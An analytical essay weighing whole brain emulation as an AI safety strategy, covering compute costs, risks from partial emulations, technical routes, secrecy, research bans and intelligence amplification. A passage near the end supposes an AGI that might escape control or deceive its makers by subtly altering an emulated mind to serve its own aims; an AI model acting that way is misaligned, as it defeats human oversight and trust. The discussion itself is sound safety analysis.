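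The starting point is a simulation that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, which would take about 200,000 chips for the arithmetic alone. Nearly all of this would be wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of the updates nothing would have happened. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it. The limit is then memory, because the chips have to hold the state of every synapse whether or not it is active. That comes to about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

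3.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes per chip ≈ 44,000 chips.

The memo rounds this to 40,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses might bring it down to 10,000 or 20,000, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still behave properly without them. At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation using 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

It wouldn't run very fast either. The chips must exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At five times human speed, each step would have to finish in 20 microseconds, and computing the neurons would take about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, each step would have only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough to compute the neurons. Actual simulations are much slower. The 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons used 14,000 chips and ran at 1/120th the speed of a real brain.

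These figures make some of the older hopes much less plausible. At five times human speed, Salamon's imagined project with a four-year lead would get 20 years to work on safety instead of four thousand. Running a thousand copies of a careful overseer at normal speed would take 20 million chips, half the world's stock at the end of 2026 according to the forecast the memo uses. The copies would cost $40 million an hour, or about $350 billion a year. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour by the memo's estimate, so hiring a thousand careful people would be far cheaper.

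This estimate uses today's prices, so it doesn't settle the matter. If the first emulation arrives in the late 2040s and computing has become a hundred times cheaper by then, an hour of its time would cost $400, which many employers would pay for the right person. AI would have become cheaper too, and the memo is surely right that emulations won't compete with it for ordinary work. But the reason for wanting an emulated overseer was trust, and people often pay more for that. The estimate is a much stronger objection to a plan that needs emulations soon or in large numbers.

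### Is early spending worth it?

The memo's very low estimate of what early spending on emulation would achieve is for spending $100 million. The estimate assumes that governments halt AI development, so the spending can help only by making emulations arrive before the halt breaks down.

Suppose emulations take T months to build during the halt, and early spending makes them arrive Δ months sooner. If the halt has the same small chance h of collapsing each month, the chance that it collapses during exactly those Δ months is about

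h × Δ × e^(−hT),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. This is largest when h = 1/T, which gives Δ/(eT). If the halt is much sturdier than that, the emulations will arrive in time anyway, and if it is much weaker, they will be too late anyway. The memo's author takes T to be 12 months and guesses that $100 million would save 0.3 months, so the most the spending could do is

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

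The author lowers this to 0.3%, because h is unlikely to have exactly the best value. There is then a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, and a 10% chance that politics permits a halt if they are. If both hold, having emulations in time is worth ten percentage points of risk. Multiplying everything together gives

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points.

Nearly all of these inputs are guesses, and an enthusiast could reasonably raise several of them tenfold. The estimate is most useful for showing how many things have to go right.

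The memo's estimate of the benefit also doesn't subtract the harm from speeding up AI. An appendix estimates that the same $100 million would bring AI forward by about 0.2% of a year, or 0.8 days. This assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The author calls the effect negligible.

But the benefit is tiny too. Suppose that getting AGI a year sooner adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. Then getting it 0.8 days sooner adds about 0.002 percentage points, around seven times the estimated benefit. If a year adds only a tenth of a point, the benefit is slightly larger than the harm. On the memo's figures, early spending on emulation could be mildly good or mildly bad, depending on how much risk earlier AGI adds, which the memo doesn't estimate.

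Benson-Tilsen would probably call 0.8 days the wrong kind of estimate, because it is based on what average neuroscience has done for AI. It may well hold for a project that never gets near a human emulation, but he wouldn't accept it for one that does.

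## Can brains be emulated without producing dangerous partial emulations?

Supporters of emulation mostly accept that a project can't go straight to emulating a complete person. Some still think it could avoid making anything dangerous on the way, and they have proposed several technical routes.

### Copying without understanding

The most direct route is to copy a brain without working out how it thinks. Researchers would measure how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, map the connections in one person's brain, and run the resulting emulation. This route contradicts Benson-Tilsen's claim that powerful partial emulations must come before a complete one, because it would produce nothing AI developers could use until the whole person was emulated.

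Byrnes would like it to be possible to emulate a brain without producing dangerous partial emulations. He imagines a computer file that perfectly simulates one clever, kind adult. Nobody can interpret the file, and changing it mostly breaks it. People could run many fast copies of that adult and ask them to work on alignment, but nobody could give the file ten times as many cortical neurons or replace its human drives with a drive to raise a company's share price.

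An older argument also favors scanning brains before anyone understands them. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger probably depends on the order of the research leading up to emulation. If scanning comes first, more emulations can exist at the start. For example, if a thousand people already had scans in storage when somebody worked out how to run them, all thousand could be emulated at about the same time, and presumably none would have a long lead over the rest. Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker than their others and more dependent on the scenario.

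They are more confident that emulation would be safer if it came soon, because slow computers would make its effects more gradual. They also think its safety depends a lot on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but if thieves can easily take over processing time, emulation could destabilise international politics. They lean towards the more hopeful view of security, so they tentatively recommend open science and open-source code.

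This advice is about the dangers of finished emulations. Open-sourcing the code would also release every partial emulation along the way, so somebody who accepts Benson-Tilsen's argument can't follow all of the advice. Slow computers don't help much with partial emulations. If emulating a whole human brain takes about 40,000 of today's chips, emulating a thousandth of one takes about 40, which a small company can afford. Emulation may not come soon, though. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) cited the field's record of missed goals and expected emulations only in the distant future or after AGI, if at all.

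Scanning brains first could at least shorten the stage when partial emulations are dangerous. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many possible histories of brain emulation and found that the technology holding it back varied between them. If computing power comes last, people will know how brains work and be able to run pieces of them for years before anyone can run a whole one. If scanning comes last, they will know the brain's learning rules before they can copy a person. If understanding comes last, the scans will already exist, so the gap between a dangerous discovery and a finished emulation could be short.

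Byrnes made a similar point in 2023. He thought that if complete human connectomes had already been scanned and stored, emulation might arrive at nearly the same time as other brain-like AI, and that with luck and good secrecy the world might get a few years with emulations alone. But he also saw why emulation might still take years longer. People building a brain-like AI can substitute an artificial component for any part of the brain they don't understand. People building an emulation have less freedom to do this because they have to preserve the person's existing memories.

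The larger problem is fixing a copy that doesn't work. Byrnes gives the example of the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin during suckling. They fire together every few minutes, and each burst makes milk flow. A programmer could imitate this with a timer, but researchers spent decades explaining how the individual neurons produce the bursts, even though they knew what they were trying to reproduce. Their 2008 model depended on the neurons releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. A team that didn't know what the neurons were for wouldn't even have known that its model was wrong.

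Other effects are easy to miss altogether. An animal that tries a new food and feels sick a few hours later will often avoid that taste afterwards. Certain neurons in its cortex seem to make this possible by keeping a chemical trace of the new taste for up to about eight hours. Data from these cells would baffle a researcher who assumed that a neuron responds only to the last few seconds. Researchers would know to look for the trace if they knew what the cells were for.

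AI might find such rules without any person understanding them. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to make sophisticated simulations and predictive models of neural circuits possible, and to change what scientists mean by "understanding" a brain. But a program that could predict what a circuit does from its wiring would probably also work on invented wiring, so AI developers could use it to test new designs.

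Benson-Tilsen's own objection is that a tool able to copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. This objection doesn't depend on whether anyone understands how the brain works. The best reply is that the piece would be as hard to interpret as the whole, so nobody would know how to enlarge it. That would rule out some uses, but if the piece could learn, developers could still train it and find out by trial and error which changes left it working.

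### Copies that cannot learn

A project could instead deliberately leave out the update rules and build a frozen emulation. Its makers would get a limited version of a whole brain, and AI developers wouldn't find out how brains learn.

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion from 2023, a researcher known as davidad explained why this might be enough for thinking. People can react very quickly, so each neuron involved must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can spread only about as far as the tiny gap at a synapse, so everything else must happen electrically. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. A project would therefore need to copy the membranes and synapses, including the proteins in them that shape the signals, but could ignore most of the chemistry inside the cell. Even so, he saw about a 70% chance that the membrane proteins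 would be a serious obstacle.

He also said that any process he knew of would probably produce emulations that couldn't learn or form memories. They might resemble H.M., a patient who couldn't form new lasting memories after brain surgery.

The argument from reaction times covers only quick thinking. Benson-Tilsen objected in the same discussion that most of what people care about takes more than five minutes. Another participant imagined copying an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist as the student walked into the exam, and asked whether the frozen copy would do as well. Byrnes thought it might get a decent score, because the student had done most of the learning in the months before. But he thought a frozen copy of the string theorist Edward Witten could not write groundbreaking papers as Witten does, because it couldn't build new knowledge on other new knowledge.

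Byrnes compared these copies with GPT-4, which he thought could already do much of what a frozen copy could. AI has improved a lot since then, so a frozen copy would add even less.

### Many short-lived copies

Some people hope to make up for this by using many copies. Suppose a copy of Alice has half an hour to answer a hard question. She splits it into ten smaller questions and gives each to a fresh copy of herself, who can split it again. Each copy writes down an answer and stops, and the copy that asked the questions combines the answers. AI researchers call this arrangement HCH. It assumes that people can divide hard thinking into small pieces that different minds work on separately, an assumption researchers call "factored cognition".

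With five levels of copies below the first Alice, the total is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 copies.

Together, the copies would do about 55,000 hours of work, which would take one person working full-time about 28 years. At an estimated $40,000 an hour on today's chips, the work would cost about $2.2 billion. No copy would need to stay accurate for more than half an hour.

Benson-Tilsen finds even copies lasting five to ten hours barely plausible. He worries mainly that each copy would struggle to understand enough of the problem to make progress. Even with copies that lasted several hours, he thinks the scheme might use a hundred or even ten thousand times as much computing as letting people work normally.

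He suggests investigating this without emulating anyone, by asking a scientist who took six months to solve a problem to imagine writing the best possible briefing for their colleagues after three months. The question is whether the colleagues could have solved the problem in four and a half months. If they couldn't have, the scientist had learned something that a briefing couldn't convey, and a series of short-lived copies would lose that sort of knowledge at every handover.

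Benson-Tilsen also mentions that it might help to have one copy study the problem for eight hours and then start every later copy from its saved state. But this would only work if the copy remembered what it had studied. A frozen copy would retain only what its ongoing electrical activity could hold, so the approach seems to need at least some of the update rules that the scheme was supposed to avoid.

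The person who had asked about these copies thought there was more than a 20% chance that copies lasting six months would be enough. Benson-Tilsen agreed that six-month copies were much more likely to work, but thought an emulation accurate for six months would be about as hard to build as one that lasted indefinitely.

The best argument for short-lived copies is trust. Alice can hand work to another Alice and judge the result, and both share her values, which nobody can yet say with confidence of an AI. This seems a real advantage for copies that last two weeks. It seems a smaller one for copies that last half an hour, because the living Alice could spend half an hour checking something herself for much less than $20,000.

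The scheme's supporters are not very confident in it either. In 2023, davidad was unsure whether factored cognition was true, and didn't think emulation would save the world even if it was. He said this was partly why he was no longer working on it.

### Training the missing parts

Where measurements are missing, a project could use machine learning to find rules that make the whole emulation behave correctly, so the last steps may not have to be hard.

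Zanichelli and colleagues think that models with few biological assumptions could in theory do well for small animals whose brains are much alike, because researchers could collect plenty of recordings from single neurons. Researchers can't collect that many from the human brain, where a project would have the most gaps to fill.

Training would probably make an emulation capable faster than it made it humanlike. Suppose a project doesn't know the rule by which a day's experience changes the synapses overnight. It substitutes a flexible neural network for the rule and trains the network until the emulated person remembers the previous day's lessons. Many rules would pass this test. The human rule presumably also affects how grudges fade and how repeated kindness turns into trust, but most of the others would treat grudges and trust differently. Training could settle on any rule that passes,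 so the emulated person could learn very well but have a different character from the original.

The project could also test for trust and grudges, but character is much harder to assess than exam performance. Benson-Tilsen points out that even training a model to imitate people, as developers do with language models, produces a roughly accurate imitation long before it produces something that works like a human inside.

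Others would use machine learning for nearly everything. One commenter described a plan from an emulation workshop to fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, record everything a real mouse does, and train a neural network to control a simulated mouse until the two behave alike. Participants in the 2023 discussion considered a human version, in which a large network would learn to predict brain activity the way language models learn to predict words. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, feared that this would produce something powerful but not necessarily aligned. Another participant thought it a little better than imitating words, because brain recordings reveal more about the processes behind behaviour. The system might still go wrong in situations unlike those in its training data.

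Byrnes adds that such a system would lack any childhood memory that didn't come up while the recording was running. He also worries about motivation, which depends heavily on signals such as pain, hunger and hormone levels. Much of the processing of these signals happens deep in the brain, where recording is hardest, so training would rely on guesswork for the motivations that are supposed to make an emulation safe.

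The most promising reply is to check the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. If an emulation responds like a real brain, and for the same internal reasons, its trained parts are much less likely to have introduced something alien. Researchers could do this with small animals, or with organoids, which are small clusters of human neurons grown in a dish. They could record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recordings. But an organoid has no character, so it can't be used to test whether an emulation preserves one, and nobody can record a whole human brain in enough detail to make the same comparison. Training the missing parts therefore makes the dangerous stage worse, because it adds ability without any reliable way to check that the result is still human.

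### Starting with animals

The most ordinary way to run the project would be to emulate flies, then mice, then monkeys, which would let a team fix its mistakes while the stakes were low. Early work could settle whether details such as blood flow or protein clusters matter, long before anyone ran a mind able to modify itself. Supporters of this route deny that the intermediate results are powerful.

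Bradley and Saad describe a thought experiment in which AI catastrophes in the late 2030s lead to a pause, and researchers turn to emulation as an alternative. A company called OpenMind has emulated the nervous systems of flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is about to try a human. It expects to spend a long time adjusting connections and other settings by trial and error, working in a high-security laboratory and running extensive safety tests alongside.

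The scenario is about how to treat an emulated person, but it also illustrates Benson-Tilsen's worry. By the time OpenMind starts on its first human, it can already build a working emulation of a monkey's cortex, presumably one that learns. The safety tests are for the planned human emulation, although the monkey software would be more useful to a thief.

Animal work would probably also teach researchers things in the wrong order, since those who worked their way up to humans could learn most of what makes people intelligent before they learned much about what makes them kind. The way the cortex learns seems to be fairly similar across mammals, so a discovery in mice should carry over well to humans. Social drives may not, and Byrnes has serious concerns that human ones differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

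Stopping at fly brains would avoid this problem, because flies have no cortex. Emulating them would help neuroscience and probably be fairly safe, but it wouldn't produce a trustworthy human mind.

### Learning where kindness comes from

Byrnes instead proposes mapping brains mainly to find out where human kindness comes from. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex and several other regions, learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives that make some things feel good and others bad. In a toddler, the learning subsystem works out where the biscuits are and how to open the tin, while the steering subsystem makes a biscuit pleasant when the child is hungry and a burnt finger unpleasant. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem also contains the social instincts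 from which friendship and morality develop.

Byrnes wants researchers to understand the steering subsystem first and the learning subsystem as long afterwards as possible. If the order were reversed, developers would have learning algorithms powerful enough for AGI but wouldn't know how to give them a drive to be compassionate. Emulations would have the same problem. Byrnes tentatively suggests that people could run a copy with the wrong drives for a minute or so and ask it what felt wrong.

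Mapping connections fits this plan because the drives come from many small, specialised groups of neurons. A map wouldn't replace detailed studies of each group, but it could show which ones to study first. It would reveal much less about how the cortex learns, if Byrnes is right that a connectome is only a snapshot. This route is therefore based on the view that some important parts of the brain aren't useful for making AI more capable. It also doesn't need a finished emulation, since the knowledge could help people design rewards for other kinds of AI.

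IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal from an American think tank in which Byrnes says he played some role, turns this into a budget. It asks Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals with different social lives:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse,
- a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs,
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and closer to primates, and
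- a naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies.

The first complete mouse map would be ready by the end of the second year, and the later brains would cost less because the project could reuse its equipment. Researchers could then compare the maps to choose which neurons to test. For example, if some group of neurons had far more connections in the vole than in the mouse, they could switch it off in living voles and see whether the animals still formed pairs.

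Benson-Tilsen thinks that publishing a connectome would probably make it significantly easier to build a partial emulation, and he doubts that anyone can learn much about alignment from mouse brains. He compares the plan to building frontier AI systems in order to study them, where people also accepted some progress in capabilities in return for safety. He is less sure of these objections than of his case against projects that aim at a whole emulation.

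IFP's plan gives him some reason to worry. It would map entire brains, including the cortex, and publish everything. Its listed benefits include training students in brain-inspired AI engineering, and in the final year it would hold a workshop with military and intelligence research agencies to plan spin-offs, including neuromorphic ones. Byrnes expects maps of the cortex to add little to what AI developers could already learn. A more cautious project could publish only the hypothalamus, the brainstem and their connections to other regions, which would still provide most of what Byrnes wants while giving everyone else less.

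The benefit is harder to judge. A map doesn't show which cells produce compassion, so researchers would still need a theory of what to look for, and Byrnes says only that he has ideas. People also might not want to copy some kinds of cooperation found in other species. Naked mole-rats, for example, work together within a colony but attack strangers. Byrnes hopes for a rough human connectome by about 2040, or 2050 if money is short. That would be too late if AGI arrives in the next ten years, in which case researchers may have only the small mammals to learn from.

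### Instruments that favour whole emulation

Eth accepts that work on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI first, and looks for a tool that would help emulation more than it helps neuromorphic AI. He suggests nanoscale neural probes, devices far smaller than a cell that would sit inside a living brain. Together, many probes could monitor every neuron in a large circuit and track many different chemical signals at once. Nobody had built such probes when he wrote in 2017.

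He argues that much of the brain's information processing happens at the nanometre scale, inside cells and synapses. An emulation has to get these details right, and existing instruments can't observe them across large circuits in a living brain. Designers of neuromorphic AI need only general principles, and can use their own algorithms where they don't understand the brain's. So probes should speed up both, but emulation more.

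Suppose, for illustration, that without probes neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2064. If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by nine, emulation arrives first, in 2055, and neuromorphic AI follows in 2057. But if they bring emulation forward by only five years, to 2059, neuromorphic AI still arrives first, and three years sooner than it would have without probes. Eth's case therefore depends on how much more the probes help emulation, which he doesn't estimate.

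He also considers the risk that probes would help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI. He thinks probes are more likely to change whether emulation or neuromorphic AI comes first, because those two technologies are similar and will probably arrive close together. De novo AI now looks likely to arrive well before either of them, in which case probes would probably not change either order.

The strongest reason to doubt the plan is that Eth's probes would supply the details an emulation needs but might also give AI developers the general principle they would most like to have, which is how the cortex learns. The probes could record the same synapses before and after a living brain learns something, and researchers need that data to work out the rules by which synapses change.

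Eth could reply that neuroscientists will find that principle anyway. He warns that if probes lag far behind the rest of neuroscience, people will understand enough to build neuromorphic AI but not enough to build an emulation. This is a good reply if other methods are close to revealing the update rules. If they aren't, probes could start the dangerous stage. Nobody knows how close they are, and Eth describes most of his conclusions as uncertain and open to revision.

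### Danger removed, or benefit lost?

| Route | What happens to the danger | What happens to the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without understanding | Falls a good deal, if anyone can do it | Stays, but pure copying will probably fail |
| Copies that cannot learn | Falls, because the update rules stay unknown | Mostly disappears |
| Training the missing parts | Rises | Falls, because the result is less human |
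| Starting with animals | Stays low for flies, then rises with mammals | Arrives only with a human emulation |
| Mapping the innate drives | Probably small, but disputed | Undecided, and doesn't require an emulation |
| Neural probes | Undecided | Undecided |

None of the six routes clearly removes the danger while keeping the benefit of a finished emulation. Frozen copies come closest to removing the danger, but they also lose the benefit, because the danger and the benefit both depend on the update rules. Mapping the innate drives looks most promising, largely because it could be useful even if nobody ever emulates a person.

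## Can secrecy, a halt or a different order of development avoid the danger?

None of the technical routes clearly removes the danger, so some people accept that an emulation project will make dangerous discoveries, and they try to control who learns about them and when.

### Keeping everything inside one project

One large organisation could do all the research in secret until it had emulated a person. It would still build partial emulations, but AI developers would never see them. Benson-Tilsen accepts that such a project wouldn't speed up AI as long as nothing leaked. He doubts that anything so large could stay secret, because people change jobs and take what they know with them. News that something works also encourages outsiders to reinvent it, even if they never learn the details.

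The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a good test of secrecy because historians know a lot about it. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Managers told people only what their jobs required, and most of the workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge didn't know it was for a bomb. Germany and Japan never learned much about the project.

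The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from giving Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb before the Americans tested it in July 1945. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was a close copy. Earlier, in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded from their silence that they must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

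Staff who leave a secret project may be less likely to leak than staff who stay. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project, and revealed no secrets. Fuchs passed on the bomb's design while he was still working there.

Leaks would probably hurt a sealed emulation project more than they hurt the Manhattan Project. The United States still had the bomb four years before anyone else, even though the Manhattan Project leaked badly. But that project took only about three years from its start to the first test, while emulating a human would probably take decades, leaving more time for leaks. The Soviet Union also had to build reactors and make plutonium before it could use what the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it. AI developers already have the chips they would need to use a leak, and a description of how the cortex learns might fit on a few pages.

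A sealed emulation project would also be hard to start without being noticed. According to Schons, the few hundred people in the field work in separate academic laboratories. If most of them joined the same project and stopped publishing, AI companies would infer, as Flerov did, that secret work was under way, and could offer some of them higher salaries to leave.

The risk depends mostly on how many people know the dangerous results and for how long. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people know them and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in any given year. The chance of at least one leak in three years is

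1 − 0.999^(200 × 3) ≈ 45%.

The chance of a leak over 20 years is 98%, but it falls to 33% if only 20 people know the secret. A sealed project would therefore do best to leave the update rules until last and tell very few people about them, although a small group would probably take longer to work them out.

Keeping a project secret hides the dangerous stage for a while but doesn't avoid it. Benson-Tilsen doubts that good people can safely do dangerous research. A talented team that almost nobody else believes in might get surprisingly far without finishing, and then there would be more to leak.

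Secrecy suits alignment research even less well than emulation. A secret alignment project loses outside criticism and help, and if its researchers discover how to align AGI, they must either tell the companies building it or build it themselves. A team that finishes an emulation doesn't face this choice because it can run the emulation itself.

### Funding emulation during a ban

Governments could instead ban AGI research and pay for emulation while the ban lasts. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's case considers this the safest plan and gives emulation less than a 5% chance of competing with AI companies in a free market. This is partly because nobody yet mass-produces the scanners and an emulated mouse might not bring in much revenue. A ban would give emulation time to catch up. Fewer people could also use a leaked partial emulation, because training a large AI on it would be illegal.

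Benson-Tilsen replies that "WBE research is AGI research." He calls it a kind of covert research on AGI algorithms, which would weaken the ban from within.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) divides AGI research into "Red", which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, and "Blue", which looks for new ideas. Governments can find Red research by looking for the data centres, power lines and chips it needs. Blue research is harder to find because it needs little more than an ordinary computer and some colleagues to talk to. A ban would therefore mostly stop Red research, but an emulation programme would produce the kind of ideas that Blue researchers want.

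Byrnes doubts that anyone can stop basic research. He points out that it is still legal everywhere to do basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap or let people make plagues in a garage, and that nobody has the job of checking. He says the United States once tried to control the export of an algorithm, but the attempt was ineffective and the courts found it unconstitutional.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that a ban can't last forever, but thinks that a treaty, professional norms and social stigma together could delay AGI significantly. In this view, society could make people afraid to share their ideas about AGI and guilty about having them, even though governments couldn't stop people from thinking about it. Byrnes considers this extraordinarily unlikely. He says people have been warning about AI since Alan Turing, and almost nobody cared until superintelligence seemed close. Even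 now, most support is for restricting the kind of AI that seems close.

Byrnes also warns that researchers looking for something more powerful than language models already present their work as good for safety, and can tell pause campaigners that they dislike language models too. He thinks most of these researchers are sincere. An exemption for emulation would make this easier, because they could describe almost any project on how brains learn as a step towards emulating a brain. If the ban depends on stigma, as Benson-Tilsen hopes, paying hundreds of scientists to study the forbidden subject would also make it respectable again.

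Suppose a ban has a 3% chance of collapsing each year and emulation takes 25 years with generous funding. The ban then has a 47% chance (0.97²⁵) of lasting long enough. If the emulation programme produces enough new ideas to raise the yearly risk to 5%, that chance falls to 28%. Without funding, if the yearly risk stays at 3% but the work takes 50 years, the chance is 22%. So funding could make emulation more likely to arrive in time even if Benson-Tilsen is right that it weakens the ban. But the ban would also be more likely to fail early, leaving AI developers with new partial emulations before anyone had emulated a person.

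As of December 2026, no government has banned AGI research and no treaty restricts it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, discusses whether chip tracking, limits on training runs, facility inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could delay AGI. All of these measures would work much better against Red research than against Blue. The leading companies keep releasing stronger models, and even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, rejects a pause.

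A ban would delay the dangerous stage, but an emulation programme would shorten that delay. Alignment research would probably benefit more from the extra time than emulation would, because researchers could spend years studying existing models without making anything more capable, whereas a project to emulate a person can't make much progress without finding out how brains learn. Theoretical work on alignment would still produce some Blue ideas, so a strict ban might have to restrict it too.

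### Waiting for somebody else to find the learning rules

An emulation project could also wait until another group discovered how the brain learns. Benson-Tilsen thinks a race to finish an emulation might be worthwhile in that case, among others. The project would have less left to do by then, which he thinks could make a sealed project more realistic.

But the emulation project might have very little time. The group with the discovery could test it on ordinary chips straight away and might have a product within a year or two. The emulation project would still have to scan a human brain, model its innate drives and check that the result behaved like the original person. If Flourish made its breakthrough in 2031, as it hopes, and the first rough human connectome arrived in 2040, as Byrnes hopes, the emulation would be at least nine years behind.

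So a project that planned to use this opportunity would have to do nearly everything else beforehand, including scanning brains and studying the drives, and keep the results ready. It might also have to keep its scans private, so that nobody else could use them to build partial emulations.

It might not even know when to start. Astera would probably publish such a discovery, but a company would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, so the first sign could be an unusually good AI.

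If the emulation project waits, it leaves the dangerous stage to somebody else. This isn't an objection to the project, which would do less harm by waiting than by making the discovery itself. But waiting is only a plan for getting something good out of a bad situation.

Alignment researchers can use the same strategy more easily, and Byrnes already advises them to. They can start designing a reward function now, with little money, and revise it when the learning algorithm appears. An emulation project would have to spend billions of dollars before it knew whether anybody would find the missing piece.

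### Having AGI build the emulation

Another possibility is to build AGI first, have it work out how to emulate a person, and rely on the emulated person for whatever comes next. Partial emulations would then matter much less, because AI developers would already have AGI and would gain little from a piece of artificial cortex. But the world would first have to survive de novo AGI, and most supporters of emulation wanted to avoid that risk.

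The plan assumes that AGI is clever enough to do neuroscience that people can't, but is either trustworthy or too weak to escape control. It also assumes that this stays true for the year or more that the work would probably take. Meanwhile, everyone with an AGI would have to avoid improving it, although improving it would be easier and more profitable than emulating a brain. This seems unlikely without a worldwide halt, so the plan depends on the kind of agreement that Byrnes doubts anyone can reach.

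*Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a general objection to handing such problems to AI. An AI that can solve a problem that has stumped the best human researchers is probably smart enough to be dangerous. For alignment, people also have no correct answers to train it on and no way to check whether its proposals are safe.

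Emulation looks somewhat better here, because people can check parts of the work. If an AI proposes rules for how synapses change, researchers can test them on living neurons. They can also test whether a copied mouse remembers its maze. It would be much harder to check whether a copied person had kept their character, or whether the AI had made a subtle change that served its own aims. An AI that wanted to deceive its makers would therefore have a very good opportunity, because they would intend to trust the mind it designed.

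Companies already use AI for alignment research, which has the same weakness, because people can't yet verify that a superintelligence is safe. But alignment research can improve the AI that does it, so each trustworthy model can help align the next. An emulation can't help in this way until it is complete.

### Making people smarter first

Human intelligence amplification means making people much better at solving hard problems, usually by biological methods. Benson-Tilsen, who works on it and posts online as tsvibt, thinks it is the only way forward. He thinks people now alive probably can't solve the philosophical problems of AGI in the few decades available. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the methods. He aims to create many people who are seven standard deviations (105 IQ points) above average, a level he estimates about one person in a trillion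 reaches.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Editing adults' genes | Add variants linked to high IQ to brain cells | Editing damages DNA, and many of the genes matter mostly in childhood |
| Signalling molecules | Return parts of an adult brain to a more childlike state of learning | Some connections may be gone for good, and the side effects are unknown |
| Linking brains with electrodes | Connect distant brain areas, or two people | Implants have fewer than 10,000 connections and may need over a million |
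| Transplanting neurons | Add more than 100 million neurons grown in a dish | The surgery is risky and the new tissue might not integrate |
| Germline engineering | Have a baby from a cell with many variants linked to high IQ | Nobody can yet reliably make such a cell develop normally |

He prefers germline engineering. Researchers can already give a genome a score that predicts IQ, and he says the best scores explain more than 12% of the variation between people. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of this share. He rounds it down to one third, so a genome that scored ten standard deviations above average would be expected to raise IQ by

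10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 points.

No living person's genome scores nearly this high. Laboratories would have to edit cells many times or select among them repeatedly, and nobody knows whether the prediction would still hold so far outside the normal range. Fifty points is less than half of his target, so he would need better scores, stronger selection or parents who were already exceptional.

The safety advantage is that the scores can be used to predict which genome will probably produce a cleverer person without knowing how a brain works, so they wouldn't help anyone program a mind. A project that only half succeeded would leave some moderately cleverer children, whose brains nobody could copy or make a thousand times bigger. Benson-Tilsen also expects an enhanced child's values to drift less than an emulation's, because the child would still grow up as a human.

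Linking brains with electrodes is less clearly safe. Benson-Tilsen concedes that it may require better access to the brain, which could also help people copy what brains do. He says he would accept some of that risk for a method that worked.

Germline engineering to make people cleverer would avoid creating partial emulations, but those people might build dangerous AGI themselves. Byrnes expects them to do better alignment and capabilities research, which would leave the world in much the same position.

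Benson-Tilsen has made a long list of ways this could happen, though he doesn't believe all of them. A shortage of new ideas limits progress in Blue research, so cleverer people would speed it up a lot. Persuading politicians to regulate AI mostly takes time and effort, so cleverer people would speed it up less. Capabilities researchers can also try many ideas in parallel, so they can use large numbers of fairly clever people. He thinks alignment needs a few extraordinary people who can keep many constraints in mind and notice their own mistakes.

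Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally wouldn't get alignment solved before AGI arrives. Suppose that at the current pace alignment would take another 40 years and AGI would take 25. If cleverer people doubled the speed of both, alignment would take 20 years and AGI would take 12.5. AGI would still come first, and the world would have less time to do anything else. For both to finish at the same time, alignment research would have to go 3.2 times as fast while capabilities research only doubled in speed.

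In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) gives several reasons to expect cleverer people to help anyway. Good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, just as healing a patient takes more medical knowledge than cutting one open. Intelligence should therefore help more with alignment than with building just any AGI. AGI builders also depend less on understanding because they can keep trying until something works, whereas alignment researchers won't get a second try if a misaligned AGI kills everyone.

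He also expects the cleverest capabilities researchers to see the danger and stop, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. One commenter, who assumed an IQ of 145 for the sake of argument, pointed out that millions of people must be cleverer and that almost none of them work on AI risk, even now that everyone has heard of AI. Some of the cleverest people in the world are building AGI. Giving up an exciting, well-paid job because of a danger probably takes different qualities from seeing the danger, and choosing people for their IQ doesn't select for conscience or courage.

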